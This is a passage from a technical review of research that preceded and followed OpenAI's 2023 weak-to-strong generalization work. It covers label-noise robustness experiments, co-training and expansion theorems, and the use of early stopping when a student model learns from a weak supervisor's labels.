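The survey also reported a discouraging analysis of loss functions by Naresh Manwani and P. S. Sastry. They called a loss robust if label noise leaves the trained classifier's accuracy unchanged. Counting mistakes is robust to uniform noise, but the log loss, which is the cross-entropy used in naive finetuning, is not. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because a student can fall short of its strong ceiling and still outperform its labels. It also doesn't contradict the theorem by Priebe and colleagues, which concerns networks flexible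 enough to learn the correct probabilities. With a more limited model, such as a linear one, random label flips can shift the boundary between the classes.

Research on discriminant analysis found that random errors did more harm than systematic ones. This method draws a straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. Peter Lachenbruch showed that random errors leave the boundary in place if the sample is large and both classes have the same error rate. In a later paper he assumed systematic errors, with every point beyond a certain distance from the centre of its class getting the wrong label. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, although its apparent accuracy, measured against the faulty labels, became misleadingly high.

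A follow-up compared three kinds of error at equal rates. Random errors distorted the boundary most. Errors that occurred at a small constant rate beyond a certain distance from the centre did less damage, and errors that became gradually more likely with distance did the least. This is probably because the method relies on class averages, and a mislabeled point shifts the average of its new class much more if it comes from deep inside the other class than if it comes from near the boundary. The distance-based errors were systematic, but this particular student could not learn them because a straight boundary can't reproduce a rule such as "wrong if far from the centre".

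### Experiments before 2023

Computational linguists had demonstrated both the success and the failure by 2008. Their field relies on people to label speech and text, and its rule of thumb was that labels are good enough if κ, a measure of agreement between two labellers, is at least 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argued that the pattern of the disagreements mattered more. To test this, they needed to know the true labels, so they generated artificial data with one five-valued feature and five possible labels.

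One simulation study trained a small neural network on 2,000 examples with faulty labels, then tested it on 1,000 more against both the faulty labels and the true ones. It repeated this at 200 levels of labelling quality, measured by κ (agreement corrected for chance), and eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the faulty ones, even at very low κ. In a second version, the simulated labeller overused the rarest label. When κ was low, the network overused it too, and scored higher against the faulty labels than against the true ones. This inflated score appeared below a κ of about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong, but could appear even above 0.8 when it was weak.

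Reidsma and Carletta made the same comparison as Burns and colleagues, between how often a student agrees with its supervisor and how often it is correct. A student that agrees with its labels more often than with the truth has learned some of the labels' errors. Reidsma and Carletta called this "a commonsense result".

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested how much label noise neural networks can tolerate. The researchers kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added increasing numbers of examples with random labels. On the MNIST digits, they added 100 for every correct one, so about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct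 one. On ImageNet, with five per correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

This tolerance required a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten random labels per correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 examples in all. With 50 random labels per correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 examples.

Rolnick and colleagues then made the errors less uniform. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they gradually made one wrong label more frequent for each digit. They tried wrong labels that networks often confuse with the correct one, ones that networks rarely confuse with it, and ones chosen at random. In all three cases, this did little harm until the favoured wrong label was about as common as the correct one. Accuracy then fell to roughly 50%, about what guessing at random between the two labels would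 give.

This collapse follows from the majority argument, which also implies that accuracy would have fallen towards zero if the wrong label had become more common than the correct one, but the experiment stopped when the two were equally common. The noise also depended only on the digit's class, so no group of images within a class had mostly wrong labels while the rest had correct ones. A weak supervisor does produce such groups. The paper's title is therefore broader than its experiments can support for weak-to-strong learning.

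### Realistic errors

In 2014, Frénay and Kabán wrote that it was still unclear which kind of label noise was most realistic. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), Jiang, Huang and colleagues at Google studied how networks cope with real errors, which they found through image search. They searched for the names of 100 everyday classes (Mini-ImageNet) and 196 car models (Stanford Cars), then paid workers to check whether each image matched its label, gathering about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They replaced correct training images with wrongly labeled ones from the web at ten rates from 0% to 80%, and compared the results with those from randomly flipping labels at the same rates.

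The table gives each network's peak accuracy during training, averaged over the ten rates, with no corrective method.

| Training | Random flips | Web errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 70.0% | 82.4% |

The real errors did less harm than random ones in three of the four comparisons. The exception is hard to interpret because the students had already learned the same classes from ImageNet's true labels during pretraining, as Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

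This result conflicts with the weak-to-strong findings less than it first appears to, because many of the wrongly labeled web images belonged to none of the classes. If a search for one car model returns a picture of a dashboard, the network learns something false about dashboards, but the test contains no dashboards. A weak supervisor, by contrast, mislabels the same kind of examples that appear in the test. Rolnick and colleagues had already found that randomly labeled images reduced performance on CIFAR-10 only about half as much when they came from a different collection, and that images of pure static did no noticeable harm.

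Jiang and colleagues also found that web errors were harder to correct than random ones, even though they could be less harmful. With half the Mini-ImageNet labels wrong, their method raised peak accuracy by 16.3% for random flips and only 2.4% for web errors.

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) came closest to the 2023 set-up in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They split a dataset in two, trained a pool of "rater" models on the true labels of one part, and had these models label the other part with hard predictions. They then trained new models on those predictions and tested them against the true labels. The 2023 work produced its weak labels in the same way, except that it did not use a pool of raters.

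They also checked whether model errors resemble human ones, using 10,000 photographs with about 50 human labels each. They raised the share of human errors to match their simulated data, then measured how far each set of simulated labels was from the human labels, where 0 means identical. At the lowest noise level, the distance was 0.180 for the rater models and 0.207 for random flips. The model errors were only slightly more human-like than the random ones.

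At equal error rates, the rater models' labels tended to be harder to learn from than random flips on two-class tasks, and easier on tasks with many classes. The two-class result agrees with Burns and colleagues, whose language tasks were all yes-or-no questions, but the many-class result is the opposite. One possible explanation is that models mislabel mostly hard images, whereas random flips mislabel easy and hard images alike.

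The pool of raters is an important difference. Gu and colleagues picked one rater at random for each image, so r(x) was the share of raters that got the image wrong. If three out of ten raters misjudge a certain kind of image, most of its labels are still correct, and a student can average the errors away. With a single supervisor, the student has no other raters' labels to average over.

### Verdict: direct precedent for the success, partial for the failure

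By 2022, researchers had repeatedly shown that models can learn successfully despite randomly flipped labels, and had proved this in general form. The 2023 experiment used the same kind of flips, so anyone familiar with the earlier work would have expected it to succeed.

Earlier studies partly anticipated this failure. Reidsma and Carletta had shown that a network learns its labeller's errors if they form a pattern, and Rolnick and colleagues had found the point at which a network learns a wrong label instead of the correct one. But the errors in both studies depended on the class and not on the individual example, and neither student was a large pretrained model. Gu and colleagues studied errors that depended on individual examples, but these came from many supervisors. None of these studies included an equivalent of the 2023 experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which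 changed how easily the student could copy the errors without changing the errors.

From the older work, a reader in early 2023 could have predicted the appendix's results for the two extremes, random errors and errors that are trivial to copy. That work was much less useful for predicting what would happen with an ordinary weak supervisor, whose errors are neither. Systematic errors did more harm than random ones in some experiments and less in others, depending on the number of classes, the source of the errors and the type of student. These results would not have led a reader to expect that GPT-4 would recover a large part of the performance gap on language tasks.

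## Earlier theorems on weak teachers and their later reuse

Experiments before 2023 gave conflicting hints about systematic errors, but since at least 1998 theorists had been asking when a student can learn from a flawed teacher's labels and become more accurate than the teacher. Averaging over repeated labels can't remove an error that the teacher makes every time, so each theorem needs another assumption, usually about how examples relate to one another. Whether a theorem anticipated the 2023 results depends mostly on whether its assumptions fit them.

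### Two views of one example

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples with two parts, or views, either of which is enough to determine the correct label. A university web page, for instance, has the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Suppose links containing "my advisor" often lead to professors' home pages. A rule that labels pages this way is a weak supervisor that uses only the links, and its labels can train a student that uses only the words on the page.

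The rule needs to be only slightly informative. It has to apply to a reasonable share of pages, and those pages have to be professors' home pages noticeably more often than pages in general. Blum and Mitchell proved that a student can then reach any desired accuracy with no further labels if its learning method can cope with random label noise and the two views are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that, among pages of the same class, knowing the wording of the links doesn't help predict the wording of the page.

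The rule makes the same mistake every time it is applied to the same link, but the student's input doesn't include the link. The professors' pages that the rule misses read just like the ones it identifies, so the errors are random relative to the student's input.

Suppose 20% of pages belong to professors, and a rule picks out 10% of all pages and is right about half of them. The rule misses 75% of the professors' pages and wrongly flags 6.25% of the others. A student that always predicts the more common label would conclude that no page belongs to a professor. Blum and Mitchell showed that learning is still possible as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. Their learner, unlike naive finetuning, flips some of the negative labels at random to give both classes the same error rate. In this example, flipping about 41% of them makes both error rates 44%, and the theory of random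 noise applies because that is below one half.

Blum and Mitchell doubted that real views are independent in this way. They wrote that their theorem could be read as "showing why this is not really so plausible after all", since it makes learning from unlabelled data look too easy. Their method still worked well in an experiment that started with 12 labelled web pages and two classifiers, one for each view. In each round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both classifiers then trained on those labels. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for classifiers trained on the 12 pages alone. However, the 12 pages and their true labels stayed in the training set throughout.

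The theorem doesn't cover the 2023 experiments because the student model received the same text as its supervisor, including whatever had caused the supervisor's errors.

### From independence to expansion

Six years later, Balcan, Blum and Yang's *Co-Training and Expansion* replaced independence with a much weaker assumption. In one of its examples, the data in each view falls into clusters, and each cluster in one view goes with only three clusters in the other. The label of one page determines the label of its whole cluster, then those of the three associated clusters of links, then those of further clusters of pages. The labels spread to every cluster as long as no group of clusters is nearly cut off from the rest, a property called expansion. In their version, the number of examples on which exactly one of the two learners is confident must be at least a fixed fraction of the number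 on which both are confident or the number on which neither is, whichever is smaller.

The proof also requires that the learners are never "confident but wrong", so the result is about spreading correct labels. A teacher that mislabels a large share of its examples violates the proof's main condition. For wrong labels, Balcan and her co-authors offered only a rough calculation, which predicted that the labelled region would grow exponentially while its accuracy declined slowly, then quickly once most examples had labels.

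Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012), in *Learning from Weak Teachers*, modeled the errors more realistically. Their weak teacher is usually right in regions where all the examples have the same label, and becomes less reliable near the boundary between classes. This resembles a small model that fails on hard questions. But their learner, unlike the 2023 students, could also get correct labels from an expert for examples it chose, and they proved that weak labels reduce the number of expert labels it needs.

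### How correct labels can outvote a wrong one

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved the closest earlier theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They called two examples neighbours if small changes that should not affect the answer, such as cropping an image, can make them nearly identical. A class has (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set containing at most a fraction *a* of the class has a neighbourhood, which includes the set itself, that is at least *c* times as large as the set or covers the whole class.

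Take ten negative film reviews, of which a supervisor labels eight correctly. It mistakes reviews A and B for praise because both contain the word "brilliant". A and B each have three neighbours that make the same complaints in other words, and the supervisor labels all six of these correctly. Now suppose that the student has to give neighbours the same label:

- If the student copies the mistake on A, it must also call A's three neighbours positive, so it contradicts its supervisor three times.
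- If it calls A negative, it contradicts its supervisor once.

The student that fits the labels best therefore corrects both mistakes, although it is trained without true labels and the supervisor would repeat the mistakes every time. A's neighbourhood contains four reviews, including A, so the expansion factor c is 4. If A and B were sarcastic and resembled only each other, the pair's expansion factor would be 1, and the student could copy both mistakes without being inconsistent.

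For the general theorem, the supervisor must mislabel less than a third of every class, and c must be greater than 3. The student's training must also include a consistency penalty for giving neighbours different labels. Under these conditions,

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × supervisor's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here μ is the share of examples so close to another class that a small change could alter their true label. The c in this formula also cannot exceed 1 divided by the supervisor's error rate on its worst class. If the supervisor mislabels 15% of each class, c is 6 and μ is 1%, the student's error is at most 6% + 2.4% = 8.4%.

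Wei and colleagues presented this as an explanation of the "perhaps surprising fact" that self-training often improves on the model that supplied the labels. Their theorem, proved by 2020, shows that a student can outperform its teacher even when the teacher's errors are entirely systematic and the student trains without true labels.

However, the formula has no term for the student's size or pretraining. It gives a small student and a large one the same guarantee if both minimise the same training objective, so it can't explain why the performance gap recovered rose with student size on the language tasks. The guarantee also depends heavily on the consistency penalty, which naive finetuning lacks.

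Expansion is also hard to observe. Training examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so expansion has to hold in the whole population of possible inputs. Wei and colleagues looked for it with an image-generating network and found misclassified images whose correctly classified neighbours did not appear in a sample of 100,000.

### Strong learners from weak ones

In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) assumed that the data forms two round clouds of points, one for each class, with the density highest at the centre of each cloud. A linear classifier labels a batch of new points, and training on those labels moves its boundary away from the points. Repeating this with the updated classifier and a new batch each time turns the boundary towards the gap between the clouds. The researchers proved that the error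 comes within any chosen distance ε of the best possible, using a number of unlabelled points proportional to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

The starting classifier can make any kind of mistake, provided its error rate is below a fixed constant. For ordinary Gaussian clouds, the published formula puts that constant at about 0.16% at best, so the "weak" learner must already be right more than 99.8% of the time. Constants in such proofs are often far stricter than necessary, and self-training may well work from a much worse start, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

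Teacher and student are also the same kind of model here. The student improves because of the shape of the data and many rounds of relabelling. The main 2023 experiments used a single round, and the student's advantage came from being a better model.

### What the theory of 2024 took over

After the OpenAI paper, several groups tried to explain its results. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) reused the idea of expansion in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their background was in programmatic weak supervision, in which people write crude rules instead of labelling examples by hand. A rule for film reviews might be "positive if it contains 'incredible', negative if it contains 'horrible', otherwise no label".

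They argued that the existing theory of such rules didn't account for how, in practice, students correct some of the wrong labels and also do well on examples that the rules don't cover. One earlier bound limits a student's error on covered examples to at most 4α(1 − α), where α is the error rate of the labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the bound is 64%, which is too high to show that the student improved on them. It also counts every uncovered example as an error, although guessing would get half of them right.

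This criticism applies to the theory of rule-based labels and not to all earlier work. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that Wei and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for correcting wrong labels. They took over the central idea, that a student can't copy a mistake without also making mistakes on correctly labelled neighbours, and changed three of its conditions:

- The student needs to agree with only most of the neighbours of most examples. Wei and colleagues had required near-perfect consistency.
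- Rules can leave any share of the examples unlabelled. The earlier theorem, adapted to this setting, needs labels for at least two thirds of them.
- Only sets of examples that the student could actually get right or wrong together have to expand, so the condition depends on the student as well as the data.

The last change makes the theory depend on the student's abilities. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but one that builds on pretrained sentence features can't fit the rule as closely, because those features place reviews with similar meanings close together.

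Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on pretrained sentence features as the student. They used language models to paraphrase reviews and treated the paraphrases as neighbours. Their expansion factor compares shares of two groups, so it can be useful even below 1. A factor of 0.85 means that if a set contains 40% of the correctly labelled reviews, at least 34% of the mislabelled ones have a neighbour in it. The table gives results for reviews the rule covered, with the student's worst error over five training runs.

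| True class | Wrong labels | Expansion factor | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews, but on positive reviews it was slightly less accurate than its labels. The bound held in both cases. On reviews without a label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from one dataset and one very crude supervisor. The expansion value is also only an estimate. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues approximated it by retraining the student many times.

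*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) brought back something like Blum and Mitchell's two views. It considers data in which some examples contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. The weak model labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn from these labels what the hard pattern means. The two patterns don't have to be independent, but enough examples have to contain both.

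### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

The theorem by Charikar and colleagues, which doesn't use neighbours, guarantees that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit between them. The guarantee holds if the student picks the function that best fits the weak labels from a convex set that contains the true function.

These conditions are essential because disagreement alone is not a sign of quality, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor. In the theorem, the student disagrees only where no function available to it can match the supervisor more closely. The truth is one of those functions, so whatever the student fails to copy must be error.

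Burns and colleagues had already observed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar and colleagues made this observation precise and used it to suggest how developers could choose between several weak supervisors. Developers can estimate each supervisor's error, subtract the misfit (the disagreement between the supervisor and the student trained on its labels), and keep the student with the lowest result. They need some true labels to estimate the supervisors' errors, but none to train the students.

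The theorem also roughly fits the SciQ experiment, because the students that could copy their supervisors had little misfit and gained little.

With limited data, the guarantee weakens by a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many examples.

The theorem's convexity condition is best suited to students that train only a final linear layer, where the weak-to-strong effect was weaker. Moniri and Hassani (2025) pointed out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when training also updated the features.

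*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even when it fits every weak label. In the case the paper constructs, the weak labels are barely more accurate than coin flips, yet the student's accuracy on new examples approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. The student has more features than training examples, so fitting the labels doesn't force it to follow the supervisor's rule on new examples. Its features also emphasise the true pattern more than the supervisor's do. With too few weak labels, the same student does no better than chance.

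### Three mechanisms in simple models

Moniri and Hassani studied models simple enough to calculate when a student outperforms its teacher. They began with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights to limit how much the model fits noise. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, a student of the same type can't outperform the teacher. If the penalty is too low, the teacher fits too much noise, some of which a student with a suitable penalty can remove. A student with more features than examples needs a penalty within a certain range to outperform the teacher, and in some cases no penalty works.

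This is close to what Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians in 1970, and unlike the other two mechanisms, it doesn't require the student to be a better model. In the second mechanism, a student can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty is lighter on the features that matter for the task, which good pretraining might lead to. In the third, a non-linear student can learn an easy, task-specific part of the answer from its teacher while keeping a hard part it already learned in pretraining. This third mechanism matches OpenAI's original explanation best, and none of the theorems from 1998 to 2021 described it.

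### When repeated self-training helps and hurts

More rounds of relabelling are not always better. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed a linear model with more features than training examples. The model first learns from noisy true labels, then repeatedly labels fresh data and retrains from scratch on those labels. Each round discards some of the noise the previous model had learned, but also some of the signal, meaning real information about the answer.

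Their formula shows how the balance changes. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples in each round, the noise in the original labels has the same variance as the signal, and the signal lies along one direction in which the features vary 25 times as much as in any other. The expected squared error then develops like this:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
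| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The first round halves the error, and the sixth brings it to its minimum. After that, the model loses signal faster than it removes noise, and with enough rounds it loses everything and the error returns to 25. If no direction stands out in the data, the error doesn't first fall and then rise.

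Under Frei and colleagues' model of the data, self-training can continue towards the best possible classifier. Wu and colleagues qualify this optimistic result but don't contradict it, because the two papers make different assumptions. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 model, each student loses both noise and signal because it has too few examples to reconstruct its teacher completely.

### Verdict: partial precedent

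The theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that theory available before December 2023 already implied that a student can outperform a systematically wrong teacher without seeing true labels, though it did not imply that GPT-4 would do so under naive finetuning.

Some of the theorem's conditions did not hold in the 2023 experiments. AlexNet mislabelled 43% of the images in the vision experiment, so it must have mislabelled more than a third of at least one class, yet the larger student still recovered about 41% of the gap. Naive finetuning also lacked the consistency penalty. The theorem as it stands therefore can't explain the results, although they don't refute it, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

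Nobody measured expansion in the 2023 experiments. Lang and colleagues' method could in principle measure it for the language tasks, where paraphrases are natural neighbours. In chess, moving one pawn can change the best move, so similar positions often need different answers. That might be why students did less well in chess, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

The vision experiment comes closest to meeting the convexity condition, because the student was a linear classifier on fixed features. But the experiment used class labels instead of numerical answers, and the student's ceiling of 74.9% suggests that the true function was not among those it could learn.

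The main gap in the older theory is that it did not analyse a student that does better because of what it learned before seeing any weak labels, which was the case OpenAI set out to test. Blum and Mitchell gave the student different information from its teacher, Frei and colleagues gave it the same model and more data, and Wei and colleagues required it to be consistent.

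## Overfitting to the supervisor and early stopping

The student models in the 2023 weak-to-strong work were often more accurate partway through training than at the end. Researchers had known for years that networks trained on noisy labels tend to improve and then get worse, and that stopping early helps. They usually explained the decline by saying that the networks memorise the wrong labels, but that explanation fits poorly when a student sees each example only once.

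### True accuracy during training

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on true labels throughout training. Their reward-modelling students trained for one epoch, a single pass over the data. Accuracy usually rose until the end when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, it often rose at first and then started falling well before the epoch ended.

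Stopping each reward model at its best point would have added about 5 points of PGR, a large gain for a task on which naive finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The students on the language tasks trained for two epochs, and stopping them at the best point added about 15 points of PGR compared with the end of training. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equals 4.5 points of accuracy.

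These figures are slightly too high, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged. Each measurement of test accuracy contains some noise, and the highest of many measurements probably exceeds the true accuracy.

Stopping by true labels is also not a usable method, and the team called it cheating. When people supervise a system on questions they can't reliably answer, they can't measure its true accuracy, so they don't know when it has peaked. The 15 points are lost to overfitting, and a developer without true labels has no obvious way to recover them.

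A developer could hold back some weakly labelled examples and stop training when the student's agreement with those labels is highest. The main language results in the 2023 paper already use this rule. Stopping by true labels instead added about 10 more points of PGR, so the rule itself gained only about 5.

### Patterns before noise

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks can fit completely random labels, which means they have enough capacity to memorise errors. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) examined what networks learn first by replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise.

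Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned rule was by searching for images whose predicted class would change if the pixels were altered too slightly to notice. Such images became much more common as the networks went from learning real patterns to memorising noise. This makes sense because a network that memorises one odd label has to treat a small region around that image as an exception.

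The basic idea predates 2017. Arpit and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Sjöberg and Ljung on overtraining, which showed that gradient-based training of linear models finds solutions with small weights first.

### A proof that early stopping works

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, randomised half of the labels in MNIST and trained a network with 4.8 million weights. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the true label for nearly all of its training images, including the mislabelled ones. After 200 epochs, it had fitted almost all the corrupted labels and did much worse on new images.

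Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error. The inputs form tight clusters, and all the members of a cluster have the same true label. The proof splits the gap between the given labels and the network's predictions into two parts:

given label − prediction = (true label − prediction) + (given label − true label)

The first bracket is what the network still has to learn, and the second is label noise. Members of a cluster are nearly identical, so almost any change to the weights moves their predictions together. The first bracket is roughly the same for the whole cluster, so a small change is enough to learn it. Fitting the noise takes a much larger change, because the noise differs between members and the network has to give different predictions for nearly identical inputs.

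Gradient descent makes the easy changes first. In a simplified, linear version of the problem, the share of an error that remains after t steps is

(1 − ησ²)ᵗ

where η is the step size and σ measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change of that kind. Suppose ησ² is 0.5 for the clusters' common labels and 0.005 for the differences within clusters. After 10 steps, 0.1% of the first error remains and 95% of the second, so the network has learned the true labels and hardly any of the noise. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the second error remains, and the network has memorised the noise too.

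Some noise gets through early, because wrong labels also shift a cluster's average. If a cluster has ten reviews whose true label is 1, and two are wrongly labeled −1, the average label is 0.6. Rounding to the nearest label still gives the right answer for all ten. The theorem therefore limits the share of wrong labels in every cluster, and in its simplified statement the limit is a quarter for labels of 1 and −1.

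Real data seems to have roughly this structure. Li and colleagues examined a network's responses to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, and found that only 10 to 20 of the σ values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

A weak supervisor can easily break this limit by mislabelling most of a cluster. The network will then learn the wrong label as quickly as it would have learned the correct one, and early stopping won't help.

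### Why the wrong labels take over

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that even a linear classifier goes through both stages. The proof assumes that the data forms two round clouds of points, with random label errors and nearly as many features as training examples.

The explanation lies in how cross-entropy weights the examples. Each example pulls on the model with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Take 80 correctly labelled examples and 20 wrongly labelled ones, and suppose for simplicity that the model gives the true class the same probability on all of them:

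| Probability given to the true class | Total pull of correct labels | Total pull of wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 8 | 18 |

Early in training, the correct labels influence the model more because there are more of them. As the model learns, their influence shrinks and that of the wrong labels grows. The two balance when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80%. After that, the model can reduce its training loss only by treating individual examples differently, and a model with enough features can do so until it has memorised every wrong label.

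Liu and colleagues used this to design a remedy that doesn't depend on choosing when to stop training. They keep a running average of the model's past predictions for each training example and add a term to the loss that rewards new predictions that stay close to that average. This maintains the influence of correctly labelled examples and weakens that of wrongly labelled ones. The table shows test accuracy with and without the extra term.

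| Dataset | Label errors | Cross-entropy | With the extra term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% of labels randomised | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% of labels randomised | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% of labels randomised | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Clothing1M | real errors, about 38.5% | 69.1% | 72.9% |

The gain was smallest on Clothing1M, a set of images from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text. Its label errors most resemble a weak supervisor's because they come from a flawed labelling process rather than being generated at random. But this comparison also used a pretrained network, so the type of error may not be the only reason the gain was smaller.

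### Pretrained language models

Most of this work used image classifiers that started from random weights. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) came closer to the 2023 set-up in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They finetuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text after randomly permuting up to half of the training labels.

They found that BERT's training had three phases. BERT first learned the general patterns, and its accuracy rose quickly. Its performance then hardly changed for several epochs, during which it did not fit the wrong labels. After that, it began to memorise them, and validation performance fell. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, behaved the same way.

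During the plateau, corrupting 30% of the labels lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. The plateau seems to depend on pretraining, because it disappeared when Tänzer and colleagues started the same network from random weights. Pretraining on images did not produce a plateau, as a pretrained image classifier began to memorise noise immediately.

Tänzer and colleagues concluded that the exact stopping point matters little for pretrained language models, and that training for a fixed number of epochs can be enough. By that advice, one or two epochs should have been safe in the 2023 experiments, but accuracy on reward modelling often fell within the first epoch.

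### Memorising examples and learning the supervisor's rule

The conflict disappears if "overfitting" refers to two different things. BERT was memorising the labels of particular examples. Random errors follow no pattern, so BERT could learn them only by seeing the same examples repeatedly over several epochs.

A student can also learn the rule behind its supervisor's errors. If the supervisor tends to prefer the longer of two chatbot replies, thousands of comparisons will show the same preference, and the student can pick it up without seeing any of them twice. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student can therefore overfit within a single epoch, without memorising particular examples. The reward-modelling results are the best evidence for this, but they may not fully rule out memorisation, because raters compared several replies to the same request and one reply could appear in more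 than one comparison.

These two kinds of overfitting have to be detected in different ways. Suppose a developer holds back some examples from a yes-or-no task whose labels have random errors. If the error rate is below one half, a more accurate model will still agree with those labels more often on average. With enough noisy validation labels, the developer can therefore tell when to stop training.

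This no longer works when the validation labels come from the supervisor the student is learning to imitate. Here is an invented example with 100 held-out questions, of which the supervisor gets 70 right:

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's correct answers where the supervisor is right | 66 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Student's correct answers where the supervisor is wrong | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
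| True accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 82% | 94% |

A developer who uses weak labels to choose when to stop training will keep the later, worse student. The 2023 language results are consistent with this. Stopping by weak labels recovered only about a third of the performance that students lost by training to the end, and the rest of the loss was not detectable from the weak labels. Classical memorisation may partly explain the recovered third, since these students saw their data twice.

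### The value of a few true labels

Seven months before the OpenAI paper, *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that weak validation labels are a poor guide to when to stop training and which settings to use. It re-examined methods for training language models on labels from crude sources such as keyword rules. Their developers had used thousands of true labels to make these choices, even though the methods appeared to need none.

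Zhu and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa on eight datasets, using ordinary finetuning and four more elaborate methods. They chose the stopping point and settings in three ways:

- **With true labels**, every method beat the weak labels it had trained on.
- **With weak labels**, the methods barely beat them.
- **With randomly chosen settings and no validation data**, the three methods that could run this way did about as well as with weak validation labels.

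A handful of true labels was often enough to bring the gains back, and the benefit usually levelled off at around 30 per class. But training on those labels usually worked better than using them for validation. With only ten per class, finetuning directly on them beat one of the best weak-supervision methods on most of the text classification tasks. Weak labels were still useful as a first stage. Finetuning on them and then on a few true labels did about as well as any of the elaborate methods followed by the same finetuning on true labels.

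A second reason not to use true labels to decide when to stop training is that a developer who has them can usually put them to better use.

The study is the closest precedent for the gap between stopping by true labels and stopping by weak ones. It used a pretrained student and systematic errors, and compared the student with the labels it was trained on. Its results were less encouraging than those of Burns and colleagues, whose language students still clearly outperformed their supervisors when the researchers used weak labels to choose the stopping point. EleutherAI later stopped its students in the same way and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement.

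Part of the difference may come from the labels, because a keyword rule is easier to copy than a finetuned model's judgement. The 2023 team also had some indirect help from true labels, since it checked its methods against them many times during development, but it held out its largest model and about half of the language tasks from these checks.

### Label correction followed by harm

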